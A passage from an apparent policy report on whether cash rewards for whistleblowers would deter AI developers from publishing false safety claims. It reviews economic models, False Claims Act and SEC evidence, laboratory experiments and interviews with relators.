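A reward that grows with the recovery gives an insider a reason to delay reporting. Depoorter and De Mot (2004), in *Whistle Blowing*, built a formal model of the False Claims Act and found that relators may let a fraud continue longer than is good for society. In the engineer's case, every further $100,000 the government loses adds $300,000 to the damages, which raises the relator's share by $45,000 to $75,000 if the government intervenes.

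The risk that a colleague will file first limits the delay. Suppose the engineer's reward is now $2 million and grows by $60,000 a month. Waiting another month pays only if the chance of a colleague filing in that time is below about 3 percent. But Depoorter and De Mot argue that this risk only partly solves the problem, because stigma and lost job prospects also deter colleagues from filing. A small evaluation team whose members all own equity might wait a long time to file.

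Programmes that pay only when the sanction exceeds a minimum can give whistleblowers more reason to wait. In an experiment described by Florida Atlantic University, such thresholds made people more likely to delay a report until the fraud had grown. Delay is especially harmful if the false claim concerns a safeguard, since customers keep using a model without the protection they were promised. A penalty fixed per violation gives less reason to wait, unless each new statement counts as another violation.

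Relators' interests differ from the public's in other ways. According to Depoorter and De Mot, a relator who can sue alone weakens the government's bargaining position and may disrupt a wider strategy covering several cases. Leder-Luis notes that relators could file too many lawsuits because they do not pay the full cost, or too few because they earn nothing for deterring other firms. He estimates that in Medicare, the savings from deterrence are several times the value of the settlements.

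### False reports and weak tips

A bounty may also tempt people to accuse honest companies. In Givati (2016), in *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards*, an employer decides whether to break the law, and an employee decides whether to make a report, which may be false. If false reports sometimes succeed, an honest employer also risks punishment and so gains less from being honest. The employer then breaks the law when:

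*G* > (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *S*

Here *p*₁ is the chance that a guilty employer is punished and *p*₀ the chance that an innocent one is. If the sanction is $60 million and *p*₁ is 20 percent, a guilty employer faces an expected penalty of $12 million, which deters a lie worth $6 million when innocent employers face no risk. But if *p*₀ is 12 percent, lying adds only $4.8 million to the expected penalty, so the employer lies.

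Givati finds that the best reward at first rises with the risk of false reports, because true reports must become more likely to keep honesty worthwhile for companies. Beyond a certain point, the necessary reward would attract so many false reports that it is better to pay nothing and accept some violations. The best reward also rises with the personal harm insiders suffer from reporting, until that harm outweighs the benefit of deterrence and paying nothing is again better. When false reports are rare, rewards are better than hiring investigators, because a reward only transfers money while an investigation uses labour.

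This suggests that bounties suit some safety claims better than others. A developer falsely accused of inventing a refusal rate can produce the test logs, but one falsely accused of understating the overall risk has a harder time proving that its judgement was sincere. The risk of wrongful punishment is therefore probably higher in the second case.

*Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, 2017) proposes punishing informants who deliberately lie, with penalties that rise in line with the rewards. It notes that malicious reports have not been a major problem in the American programmes. In the paper's model, if companies can retaliate, nobody reports until the reward reaches a certain minimum. Rewards also give companies a reason to be honest only if courts are accurate, because insiders stay silent when courts demand too much proof and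 accuse guilty and innocent companies alike when courts demand too little.

Honest informants with weak evidence are a separate problem, and Casey and Niblett think the cost of a lawsuit can deter them. Suppose a relator loses $500,000 if the suit fails. Someone with a 90 percent chance of being right will sue for any reward above about $56,000, but someone acting on a rumour with a 10 percent chance will sue only for more than $4.5 million. Rewards between those amounts attract only the well-informed. A larger reward also attracts people acting on rumours, and can lead to more fraud because the agency wastes investigations on weak tips. Nan, Tang and Zhang, in *Whistleblowing bounties and informational effects*, likewise find that a larger bounty makes a report less informative to the regulator about whether fraud occurred.

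These findings are hard to apply together to AI. An engineer with $1.7 million in equity may need a reward of several million dollars to come forward, but a reward that large would also attract a former contractor who has nothing to lose and has heard only a rumour. Protecting equity from retaliation would reduce the reward the engineer needs without making weak suits more attractive to outsiders.

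### Why the insider's motive matters

The best policy also depends on what makes up *M*. Heyes and Kapur (2009), in *An economic model of whistle-blower policy*, compare several theories of why people report. They leave out rewards and study how severe penalties should be and how often a regulator should follow up tips. Givati's summary, reproduced on the law blog barnoldlaw (2015), lists three motives: clearing one's conscience, improving social welfare and imposing costs on the employer.

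An engineer with a guilty conscience might report even if the company's penalty would be trivial. One who wants to protect the public has little reason to report unless the regulator is likely to act, and might keep quiet if the penalty would ruin the company over a small error. A vengeful employee would be attracted by a penalty that severe. Heyes and Kapur conclude that neither maximum penalties nor routinely pursuing every complaint, even when pursuit costs nothing, is generally the best policy. Moral motives appeared in at least 87 percent of the cases Beri and Baker studied, so the two inequalities probably understate how many insiders would report under a weak bounty. The inequalities also can't be used to estimate how many more would report for money.

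### Whether developers would say less

Fear of lawsuits can make a developer more honest, but it can also make it publish less. Suppose an honest developer sees a 2 percent chance of wrongly losing $60 million in a lawsuit over a published refusal rate. That risk costs it $1.2 million on average, plus lawyers' fees. If publishing the rate earns less than that, the developer does better to leave it out or to write that the model "refuses most dangerous requests", which is hard to prove false and gives the reader almost no information. Developers may stop publishing exact scores first, because those are the claims insiders can most easily check.

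Large bounties could also increase secrecy inside a company. Lin Nan and Ronghuo Zheng model a manager who finds a defect and decides whether to tell an employee, who could fix it or report it. In their model, very large rewards lead the manager to withhold the information, so reports become rarer and the defect stays (McCombs School of Business, *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*). An AI developer might similarly show each evaluator only a fragment of the results. *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire* (De Mot, 2024) raises the possibility that whistleblowing rules distort decisions about whom to hire.

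Rewards can also discourage employees from reporting internally. *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* (2018), a CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of one economic model, warns that excessive rewards may lead employees to skip the compliance department and go straight to an outside agency. A law could require them to report internally first, but Buccirossi and colleagues advise against this because guilty managers could then buy the employees' silence.

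All of this is theory, and the results of one model partly point in the opposite direction. In *Leaks, disclosures and internal communication* (Banerjee, Hu and Kim, 2024), stronger incentives to leak reduce misconduct but make a manager distort what employees hear. In a version where the manager can also distort public statements, stronger incentives make those statements more informative, because investors rely more on leaks and the manager gains less by exaggerating in public. But the manager in this model has to publish something, and a developer that can stay silent might behave differently.

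### What a duty to publish can fix

Banerjee and colleagues find that requiring better public disclosure can work better than raising whistleblower incentives, because it makes both public statements and internal communication more reliable. For AI, such a requirement would address the fear that developers will stay silent if it specified exactly what to publish and penalized omissions as heavily as lies. A rule might require developers to publish the refusal rate from every run of a named test, along with the number of requests. A developer would then be liable for omitting the figure or replacing it with "most", and an insider could report either. A federal agency could achieve much the same by withholding payment from a developer until it received those figures.

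SB 53's duty is looser, because developers can word the required summary of risk assessments vaguely. The duty does not cover tests of ordinary abilities, so a nervous developer could stop reporting them. Developers also write their own frameworks, so one that fears being sued for breaking a promise can make fewer promises in the next version, or word them so loosely that nobody can prove a breach.

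A duty to publish test results also doesn't make a developer run the tests. In Nan's *Whistleblowing and Information System Design*, a manager who expects whistleblowing may choose a less informative system for detecting defects early. An AI developer could similarly run fewer or easier dangerous-capability tests and report all the results truthfully. To prevent that, a law would have to require particular tests or bring in outsiders to run them.

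Paying those outsiders by bounty would probably fail. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models private regulators who decide whether to invest in good methods for detecting unsafe AI development. Companies observe that choice and behave safely only when the regulator is good. If regulators earn money only by catching unsafe companies, a good one has nobody to catch and cannot recover its costs, so it stops investing and the companies become unsafe again. *Both Eyes Open* recommends paying regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour they should have found. Insiders differ because they learn about false results through their ordinary work and don't rely on catching offenders for a living.

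## What studies of firms and reward programmes have measured

Economists have tested some of these predictions in American health care and corporate accounting, where informants can earn rewards. Some studies count tips or lawsuits, some add up the money the government recovers, and a few estimate whether companies cheat less afterwards. A programme can do well on the first two and badly on the third, for instance if companies treat settlements as a routine expense. The third outcome is the hardest to measure, but it matters most for AI safety claims because a bounty would exist to make system cards more accurate.

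### Whether rewards bring more and better tips

The best-known evidence is Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* They collected 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, read about 800 news articles on each, and identified who first exposed it. The company's management or board did so in 64 cases. Employees exposed 26 of the other 152, or 17 percent, more than any other group.

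Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care and 14 percent of those in other industries. Many health care companies bill the government, so an employee who exposes fraud there can often bring a qui tam suit, which few employees in other industries can do. The gap remained when Dyck and colleagues controlled for whether an industry was regulated and how many layers of management its companies had.

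But the 41 percent is only 7 cases out of 17. If journalists had exposed three of those seven first, the share would have been 24 percent. It is also unclear whether all seven employees wanted a reward. The informant at HealthSouth, a hospital company, was a vice president who filed no suit, apparently hoped to limit his own legal liability, and received a 27-month sentence.

Dyck and colleagues also argue that rewards did not lead to more frivolous litigation. They count 13 of 30 suits against health companies as frivolous (43 percent, though the paper prints 37), compared with 272 of 471 suits against other companies (58 percent). With only 30 health care suits, the difference could be chance. A bigger problem is that these were shareholder class actions, not qui tam suits. A relator's baseless complaint would appear in the data only if it also led shareholders to sue, so the comparison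 is weak evidence on whether bounties attract bad claims.

The same data include frauds from before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protected employees of listed companies from dismissal for reporting fraud but offered them no reward. Employees exposed 21 of the 114 frauds that ended before the law passed (18 percent) and 5 of the 38 that ended afterwards (13 percent). Five cases are too few to establish a decline, and the sample ends only two years after the law. Still, the data show no sign of the increase that such a law is meant to produce. Most current AI whistleblower bills also protect employees without offering a reward.

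Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, studied a much larger sample of 5,138 qui tam suits filed between 1994 and 2012. An American federal appeals court's ruling binds only the trial courts in its own region, so when a ruling made qui tam suits more lucrative, they could compare that region with the rest of the country. They used three such rulings. The first, in 1994, stopped the Justice Department from vetoing settlements in cases it had declined to join. The second, in 2002, let relators recover more than they had claimed in their first complaint. The third, in 2007, allowed penalties far larger than the damages.

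After these rulings, trial courts in the affected regions received 6.9 percent more suits, and the Justice Department spent 36.5 percent longer investigating the average suit. The share of suits it joined and the share that ended in a settlement each rose by about 3 percent. If larger rewards had mainly attracted people with weak cases, both shares should have fallen. Relators were no less likely to have complained inside the company first, which is evidence against the concern that rewards lead people to bypass compliance departments. Other regions did not lose suits, so relators do not seem to have simply moved their cases to the affected regions.

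However, a settlement is imperfect evidence of a good tip, because higher stakes can also push a cautious defendant to settle a weak case. The 1994 ruling gave the Justice Department a separate reason to join more suits, since it could no longer block a bad settlement without joining. About 2,500 suits from the period, roughly a third of the total, were still under seal, so nobody knows whether they would change the result.

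A study of health care fraud enforcement by Nguyen, however, found that stronger state incentives for qui tam suits did not increase the number or quality of cases, although the cases lasted longer. This casts some doubt on one of Dey and colleagues' results, because they treat a longer investigation as a sign that the relator brought valuable information. State fraud agencies with more incentive to decentralise enforcement also filed fewer civil cases, so private suits may partly replace public ones instead of adding to them.

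Together, these studies make it likely that larger rewards bring in somewhat more reports, at least under the federal Act, but they give no reason to expect a very large increase. The strongest estimate, an increase of about 7 percent, comes from legal changes whose value to a typical relator is hard to state in dollars.

Dey and colleagues also followed employees after they sued. They compared up to 1,168 whistleblowers with coworkers of the same sex and similar age and position. The whistleblowers' annual income was $5,500 to $6,500 lower one, five and ten years later. The expected reward was about $140,000, enough to cover the larger loss for 21 years. The income figures are rough because they are based on the median income of each person's neighbourhood.

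For an ordinary hospital or factory employee, then, rewards under the federal Act seem large enough to cover the average loss. The same $140,000 would cover only about 8 percent of the $1.7 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked at OpenAI. A reward that works in health care could therefore be much too small for AI researchers, even if they respond to money as other people do.

### Money recovered and fraud prevented

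The money a suit recovers is easy to look up, but it is not evidence that the fraud stopped. Leder-Luis tried to measure both for Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older and disabled Americans. For four groups of successful whistleblower suits, he tracked monthly Medicare spending on the type of care in question. He estimated what spending would have been without the suits, using a weighted blend of other spending that had grown in a similar way, sometimes in different years. His estimate of the savings from deterrence is the difference between estimated and actual spending over the five years after the first suit.

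| Alleged fraud | Money recovered | Estimated savings over five years | Savings per dollar recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals manipulated their costs to claim extra payments for expensive patients | $923 million | $17.5 billion | $18.92 |
| Botox's maker promoted it for unapproved uses | $600 million | −$42 million | −$0.07 |
| Hospitals admitted patients for a spine procedure that did not require a stay | $214 million | $281 million | $1.31 |
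| Hospitals admitted emergency patients unnecessarily | $172 million | $1.2 billion | $7.09 |

In total, the suits recovered $1.9 billion and saved $18.9 billion. Federal agencies and courts spent at most $108.5 million on all the health care whistleblower suits filed in 2018. But nearly all the savings come from the first row; the other three groups saved about $1.5 billion and recovered $1 billion. Medicare also tightened its formula for the extra payments in 2003, soon after the main suit began, so the suit probably did not cause the whole fall in spending. When Leder-Luis assumed more cautiously that spending would have stayed flat without the suits, the total savings dropped to $5.6 billion, still almost three times the amount recovered.

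The Botox case shows that a large recovery can come with little sign of deterrence. The manufacturer paid $600 million, the second-largest recovery of the four cases, but Medicare spending on the drug then ran slightly above the estimate of what it would have been without the suits. About two months after the settlement, regulators approved Botox for migraine, a use close to the one the settlement covered.

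These were also among the largest successful cases, and they represent only about 7 percent of the money recovered in health care whistleblower suits, so a typical suit may deter much less. Leder-Luis takes the False Claims Act as given, so he does not estimate what would have happened without any bounty. Government investigators might have found some of the same frauds later. He also leaves out any effect on types of fraud that the suits did not mention, which could make his estimates of deterrence too low.

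*Reducing Waste through Anti-Fraud Enforcement* (Howard and Leder-Luis, 2026), a newer paper, supports the last row of the table. It uses Medicare claims from 2005 to 2019 to study lawsuits over unnecessary admissions from emergency departments. After the suits, admission rates fell by 3.6 percentage points, deaths did not increase, and Medicare saved about $1.3 billion over five years. It is reassuring that this result agrees with the earlier estimate, though the two papers study the same kind of lawsuit and share an author. Both also measure the effect of litigation, not the effect of paying informants to start it.

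Checking claims before paying them sometimes works better than suing afterwards. Eliason (2025) studied ambulance companies that billed Medicare for rides their patients did not medically need. According to *Ambulance Taxis*, a summary of the research from Microeconomic Insights, lawsuits were limited because the government could not investigate thousands of small companies and had trouble collecting penalties from those it caught. Prior authorisation, a rule that Medicare must approve rides before it pays for them, solved both problems. The researchers estimate that if the rule had applied nationwide since 2003, it would have saved Medicare about $4.8 billion and cost under $30 million a year to run.

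Frontier AI developers are few and rich, so neither weakness of litigation applies to them as strongly. The comparison is still useful for federal contracts. An agency that doubts a developer's reported refusal rate could have someone rerun the test before paying, instead of hoping an engineer will sue later. A rerun would not catch a false statement about something only insiders can see, such as a filter staff had switched off for certain customers.

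### Whether companies misreport less

Studies of financial reporting are more relevant to AI safety claims because they concern the accuracy of what companies publish. Most examine the reward programme that the Dodd-Frank Act created at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which took effect in 2011. In *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, Berger and Lee (2022) had to deal with the fact that the programme covered all listed companies at almost the same time. This left no obvious group of unaffected companies for comparison, and Dodd-Frank also changed many other financial rules.

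Berger and Lee's solution relies on state false claims acts. If a state has such a law and its pension fund owns shares in a company, a whistleblower who reports accounting fraud at that company may earn a reward from the state. Some companies therefore already faced a bounty before 2011. If bounties deter fraud, the federal programme should have had more effect on companies that did not, and Berger and Lee found that it did. Chicago Booth's *Do whistleblowing laws work* reports that the companies' F-scores, which use published accounts to estimate how likely those accounts are to contain a misstatement, fell by up to 22 percent.

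In a related dissertation, Lee studied the state laws, which states adopted at different times between 1987 and 2010. Exposure to one of these laws reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 7 percent. These two results suggest that another bounty adds less where companies already face one. If so, a new reward for reporting false AI safety claims would be most useful outside federal contracting, where fewer bounties apply.

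The weakness of this research is its measure of fraud. Nobody can observe hidden fraud, and a count of detected cases is misleading because a successful bounty would expose more cases at first even if companies were committing fewer. An F-score avoids that problem, but it measures how suspicious a company's accounts look, and the company might learn to make them look normal. Companies that state pension funds choose to own may also differ from others in ways that affected how they responded to the rest of Dodd-Frank.

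Wiedman and Zhu reached a similar conclusion using different warning signs, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2018). Their measures include accruals, accounting entries that record income or costs before any cash changes hands. Managers can use accruals to make results look better, so accruals that a company's cash flow and sales don't explain are suspicious. The finding has the same weakness as the F-score, since unusual accruals often have innocent explanations.

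Wilde (2017), cited by Dey and colleagues, found less misreporting and less aggressive tax planning at companies after an employee had blown the whistle on them. Such companies have several reasons to behave better, including warier auditors and perhaps new managers. The study is therefore better evidence that exposure changes a company's behaviour than that the prospect of a reward for whistleblowers improves behaviour at other companies.

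The accounting results all show moderate effects in the same direction. They support the view that a bounty can improve published statements, which counts of tips and settlements alone could not do. But none of them comes from comparing a statement with the truth.

### Rewards that an agency pays

According to SEC records reported by Chicago Booth, the agency's whistleblower programme attracted more than 52,000 tips in its first ten years and led to almost $5 billion in sanctions. The SEC paid over $1.1 billion to 214 people, an average of about $5 million each. There was roughly one recipient for every 240 tips.

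This ratio understates how many tips were useful. Cases take years, several people may report the same fraud, and the Commission pays only if the sanctions exceed $1 million, so a tip that helps in a smaller case may earn no award. The number of tips is even less informative, since two people sent more than 14,000 of the almost 25,000 the Commission received in the 2024 fiscal year. It paid 47 people a total of $255 million that year.

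The nearest precedent for AI safety claims is a case about defective car engines. In 2016 Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai, told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration that the company was failing to deal with a defect that could make engines seize or catch fire. The agency alleged that Hyundai and its affiliate Kia had recalled more than 1.6 million vehicles too late and had given it inaccurate information about the recalls. In 2020 the companies agreed to penalties of up to $210 million, including $81 million in cash. A year later the agency paid Kim more than $24 million under a reward programme that Congress had created in 2015. The award was the programme's first and was set at the maximum rate of 30 percent.

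The reward depended on a false or late safety disclosure to a regulator, and Kim did not have to show that the government had bought any cars. Such a disclosure resembles a misleading system card much more than a false hospital bill does. The sum would also have been large enough to replace the equity of most AI engineers. But federal law already required carmakers to report safety defects and recall the vehicles, with heavy penalties if they did not, while American AI law has only the beginnings of such duties. Engine failures also leave repair records that investigators can check. And one award cannot show whether other carmakers became more honest.

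A state that copied this design for its frontier AI law would have to change the payment threshold. The vehicle programme, like the SEC's, pays only when sanctions exceed $1 million. California's SB 53 caps the penalty for a single violation at $1 million, so an informant who proved one violation would receive nothing.

The Justice Department's newest programme, by contrast, pays small sums early. Announced on 20 October 2026, it offers $10,000 to $30,000 for a tip that leads to criminal charges. EconoTimes' *Trump Describes Uncapped 1% Fraud Reward as DOJ Sets $30,000 Early-Award Limit* (2026) notes that President Trump described the reward as 1 percent with no limit, which does not match the department's rules. The programme covers health care offences and fraud against certain government programmes, and will run for an initial three years. The Treasury has committed $25 million, enough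 for about 830 awards of $30,000, and the department has sole discretion over who receives them.

In *The Joker's Wild*, an assessment for the Justice Connection newsletter, Edward Baker (2026) argues that the programme mostly duplicates existing ones. Since 2024, the department has rewarded tips about corporate health care crime that lead to forfeitures of more than $1 million, and the False Claims Act covers much of the same fraud. Baker expects the new programme to be less effective and less transparent than these, and warns that it could further erode the rule of law. He accepts that slow payment is a problem for whistleblowers, who often risk their reputation and sometimes their finances.

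In Leder-Luis's data, the median health care whistleblower suit lasted 2.6 years, and the whistleblower's median share in cases that recovered money was about $250,000. An early $30,000 could help someone who has just lost a salary, and the new programme lets recipients seek other rewards too. If it were the only reward, it would be less than 2 percent of the equity in Kokotajlo's case. Paying when prosecutors file charges also means paying for some accusations that later fail in court.

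| Scheme | What an informant can report | Who can start a case | Reward | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qui tam suit | Fraud against the government | The relator | 15 to 30 percent of the recovery | 1,297 suits filed and over $5.3 billion recovered in fiscal 2025, partly from older suits |
| SEC programme | Violations of securities law, including false statements to investors | The SEC | 10 to 30 percent of sanctions above $1 million | 214 recipients and over 52,000 tips in ten years |
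| Vehicle-safety programme | Defects and reporting violations | The vehicle-safety agency | 10 to 30 percent of sanctions above $1 million | More than $24 million in its first award |
| Justice Department's 2026 programme | Health care offences and some other fraud against the government | Federal prosecutors | $10,000 to $30,000 | Began in October 2026 |

None of these studies compares an agency's rewards with private suits for the same kind of fraud, so the choice between them rests mainly on how they work. About a third of the qui tam suits in Leder-Luis's data recovered money, far above the SEC's ratio of award recipients to tips. This gap doesn't show that relators are better informed, because anyone can send a tip in a few minutes, while a relator must first persuade a lawyer to spend months or years on the case. Lawyers therefore do much of the sorting for private suits, while an agency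 has to sort tips with its own staff.

An agency can offer whistleblowers more secrecy than a private lawsuit can. A whistleblower with a lawyer can report to the SEC anonymously, whereas a relator's name normally becomes public when the court unseals the suit. In a field where a few companies employ most of the specialists, anonymity might matter as much as the size of the reward. An agency's rewards can also cover false statements that cost the government nothing, such as Hyundai's. But an administration that prefers to work with AI companies may not act on good tips, so a developer could reasonably fear a relator more than a friendly regulator.

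### What carries over to AI

The finding that rewards attract informants probably carries over best to AI, because it depends on insiders knowing things that outsiders don't, and that is at least as true of model evaluations as of hospital billing. The size of the effect may not carry over, because AI staff may have far more to lose and far fewer possible employers.

Recoveries can measure enforcement of AI safety claims only where the law allows money to be recovered for a false statement, as it does for federal contracts but seldom for system cards. A low total would therefore be weak evidence that developers were honest, and a single contract could produce a high total.

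Deterrence would be difficult to measure for AI safety claims. Leder-Luis had nearly two decades of Medicare claims, so he could track the fall in spending month by month. Researchers on accounting fraud had the accounts of thousands of companies in a standard format. A handful of AI developers publish system cards, and they change their tests from one model to the next. Suppose six developers each release four models a year, and a quarter of the 24 system cards contain an inflated score. A reduction of 22 percent, the largest fall in F-scores, would remove one or two of those six inflated cards, which could easily happen by chance.

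A study of AI bounties would also have to count both the checkable claims that developers publish and the share that are false. The number of false refusal rates could fall because developers stopped publishing refusal rates, which would leave readers knowing less than before. Medicare billing cases don't have this problem, because when a hospital stops billing for unnecessary admissions, Medicare saves money and the lawsuit has worked.

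The best substitute for billing data would be for an independent laboratory to rerun the same published tests on each new model and record how far its scores differ from the developer's, starting several years before a bounty takes effect. If the developers' scores were usually more favourable and the gap narrowed afterwards, that would be some evidence of deterrence. Comparing developers that sell to the government with those that don't would strengthen that evidence, much as Berger and Lee compared companies with and without an earlier bounty.

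Such a laboratory would need the exact version of the model that the developer tested, including its safeguards, and either the developer's consent or a law requiring access. It could check refusal rates and scores on dangerous-capability tests, but it could not repeat a company's private judgement that the overall risk was low, or find out whether managers had followed their own framework.

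## What experiments and case studies show about why insiders report

Researchers who study real companies can count the people who reported a fraud, but not those who knew about it and kept quiet. In laboratory experiments, they can count both, because they invent the wrongdoing and decide who learns of it.

### Rewards and public approval in the laboratory

*Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) reports an experiment with 471 students in California, run over 27 sessions. In each session, six participants played the public and others worked in firms of one manager and two employees. The employees solved sums to earn money for themselves and their firm. The manager could double the firm's fund by solving harder sums or by "breaking the law", which cost each member of the public $1. Employees shared in the fund, so they gained from the manager's misconduct.

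Each employee then said whether they would report a manager who broke the law. Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7. In half of the conditions, the employee also received a $5 reward, for a net gain of $2.50. The researchers also varied whether members of the public knew that the misconduct cost them money and whether they could send the whistleblower a smiling or frowning face.

| What the public knew and could do | Employees who would report without a reward | Employees who would report with a reward |
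|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the harm, could not comment | 19 percent | 59 percent |
| Unaware of the harm, could comment | 9 percent | 40 percent |
| Aware of the harm, could not comment | 23 percent | 21 percent |
| Aware of the harm, could comment | 18 percent | 57 percent |

Across all conditions, about 17 percent of employees would report at their own expense and 46 percent for a reward. The reward made no difference when the public knew about the harm but could not comment. Butler and colleagues suggest that money may have displaced a moral motive there, but they did not design the experiment to test this. Each condition had only about 26 employees, so someone should repeat the experiment before a legislature relies on the result.

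The prospect of comments from the public reduced reporting by about 16 percentage points when the public did not know about the harm, and raised it by about the same amount when they did. Nearly all of that increase came from employees who were also offered a reward. The researchers had expected payment to make whistleblowers look greedy and so weaken the effect of approval, but they found no sign of this.

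An inflated refusal rate is probably closer to the first setting, because customers would seldom notice that a model was less safe than its system card suggested. So an engineer who reported it might expect people to see a disloyal employee rather than someone who had protected the public. That is another reason to keep informants' names secret.

The experiment provides little evidence about deterrence. Only about 8 percent of the 103 managers broke the law. Fewer did so when employees could earn rewards, but the difference was not statistically significant. Butler and colleagues also review experiments on bribery, in which rewards and amnesty for whistleblowers strongly deterred one-off bribes but had less effect when the same people dealt with each other repeatedly. Engineers and their managers usually work together for months or years, so the weaker effect may be the more relevant one.

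In a laboratory experiment, Schmolke and Utikal (2016), in *Whistleblowing*, found that rewards, fines for insiders who stay silent and even a simple command all made people more likely to report. A law could therefore require evaluators to report false results, with or without a bounty.

Butler and colleagues' experiment does not show how many people would lie for a reward, because employees in it could not accuse an honest manager. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) allowed unfounded claims, but it tested protection for whistleblowers instead of cash. Protection led to more reports of real misconduct, yet it did not bring the improvements in detection and deterrence that the paper's theory had predicted. Unfounded claims and less informative reports explained only part of this shortfall. The pending American bills on AI whistleblowers may likewise increase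 reports without making developers more honest.

### When money discourages reporting

The psychological theory of motivational crowding holds that paying people to do something can weaken their moral reasons for doing it. Feldman and Lobel (2010), in *The incentives matrix*, tested this with experimental surveys of more than 2,000 employees, comparing rewards with legal duties, protection from retaliation and liability for staying silent. In some cases, a reward led to less reporting. *Hijacking the Moral Imperative* reaches a similar conclusion from an experiment on schemes that pay whistleblowers only when the sanction exceeds a minimum.

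Feldman (2011), in *The Complexity of Disentangling Intrinsic and Extrinsic Compliance Motivations*, describes one explanation: people who receive a reward may come to believe they acted for the money and give less weight to their own moral reasons. He also cites evidence that medium-sized payments cause this problem more often than small or large ones. If the same is true of whistleblowing, a modest bounty for reporting false safety claims could work less well than no bounty.

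In the same surveys, participants predicted that they would be more likely to report wrongdoing than their colleagues, and that a large reward would motivate other people much more than a duty to report would. People who think they are unusually principled may overestimate how much others need to be paid, so designing a bounty by intuition is risky. The result also casts doubt on the surveys themselves, because they measure what employees expect to do, and employees may overestimate their own willingness to report.

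*Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing* (Fiorin, 2021) describes a field experiment with 2,040 employees of Afghanistan's education ministry. It found that paying people to report their colleagues can backfire if they think it is wrong to take money for harming a peer. Suing an AI developer may feel different to an engineer because the accusation is against a company, but it could still harm teammates, who may own shares in the company or may have changed the figure in dispute.

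A reward might avoid this problem if it went to someone other than the whistleblower. Kelly, Lennard and Tian compared cash with such "prosocial" rewards and found that prosocial rewards encouraged reporting no less than cash did. An engineer worried about catastrophic risk might like a developer's penalty to fund safety research, but that would not replace the engineer's salary.

Rewards seem to increase reporting on balance, according to a review of experiments by Wallmeier (2023) that Beri and Baker cite. The review found conflicting evidence on whether rewards crowd out other motives for reporting.

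### How far the laboratory resembles a career

The largest loss that a student playing an employee could choose in Butler and colleagues' experiment was $2.50, in a session that paid $29 on average. Kokotajlo risked about $1.7 million. The students also knew exactly what reporting would cost and that the penalty on the manager would follow automatically. They did not have to find a lawyer, wait for the government to investigate, or look for another job in a small industry.

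They also made their choice before learning whether the manager had broken the law, so they decided without the anger or fear that a real discovery might cause. Butler and colleagues cite a comparison of dozens of experiments that reduces this concern. It found that whenever asking people in advance showed an effect, asking them after the event showed it too.

The experiments are therefore better evidence of the direction of an effect than of its size. They make it likely that some people who would otherwise stay silent will report for money, but a legislature can't use them to determine whether an AI engineer needs $300,000 or $3 million.

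### What pharmaceutical relators said

For *Whistle-Blowers’ Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010) identified 42 whistleblowers (relators) in 17 federal cases that drug companies settled between 2001 and 2009, and interviewed the 26 who agreed to talk. All 26 had received a share of the settlement. The median was $3 million after lawyers' fees and taxes, and the largest was $42 million.

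Every relator Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed said that the bounty had not motivated them to take part in the lawsuit. Eleven cited their integrity, seven cited public safety or helping others, and seven cited justice. Five feared legal trouble themselves if someone else exposed the fraud. Kesselheim and colleagues warn that people may give interviewers answers that make them look good, and a relator who received $3 million has an obvious reason to play down the money.

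But only six of the 26 had set out to file a qui tam suit. The rest had gone to a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, or had filed because friends or relatives encouraged them. This suggests that a bounty can matter even when the relator is not thinking about it. A lawyer who may earn part of a large recovery has more reason to ask a client who was unfairly dismissed about fraud, and to take the case.

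Of the 22 relators who worked for the companies they sued, 18 had first tried to fix the problem internally. Iwasaki, in *Environmental Governance and Whistleblower Rewards*, argues that the desire to help others drives both internal and external reporting, and that critics are wrong to expect rewards to greatly reduce internal reports. The interviews fit that argument, but some relators also said that although the court's seal hid their names, their earlier internal complaints had already made them obvious suspects. An engineer on a five-person evaluation team would be even easier to identify.

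Eighteen of the 22 insiders described pressure from the company, including threats, offers of money and dismissal. At least eight suffered devastating financial losses, and one lost two homes, several cars and all their retirement savings. Half of the 26 relators reported stress-related health problems. The cases lasted 4.9 years on average, and only two of the 22 insiders still worked in the pharmaceutical industry afterwards. Most relators thought the payment had not been worth what they had gone through, although 22 of the 26 believed they had done something important.

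A $3 million payment would more than replace the equity that Kokotajlo risked. But these were unusually large cases that the government had chosen to join, and the typical relator in Leder-Luis's wider health care data received far less. A reward that arrives after five years also can't cover living expenses in the meantime. Kesselheim and colleagues suggest giving relators temporary income or medical benefits during the case, which might help an engineer with little savings more than a larger share at the end.

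### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker looked at a wider range of industries. They drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 1978 to 2020, and used interviews, news reports and academic work to judge why each person had acted. At least 87 percent had moral motives, often alongside others, and at least a third had a grudge. Money played a part in 27 percent of cases, even though only four of the 30 whistleblowers used a legal channel that could have paid them.

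Between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers studied faced retaliation, and speaking out harmed the careers of about half. At least 40 percent also had to overcome doubts that anyone would act on their reports. A bounty does little to ease those doubts unless the agency or court behind it is competent.

Beri and Baker propose an AI whistleblower office that would pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting sanction. They suggest a higher share for AI unless sanctions are large enough to compensate informants for the careers they may lose. The reward should always be smaller than the sanction, or a company and an employee could stage a violation and split the profit. The office would accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform, and it would advise people who were unsure whether their evidence showed a breach. They also suggest that people who already have strong reasons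 to look for wrongdoing, such as auditors, might not need the same reward.

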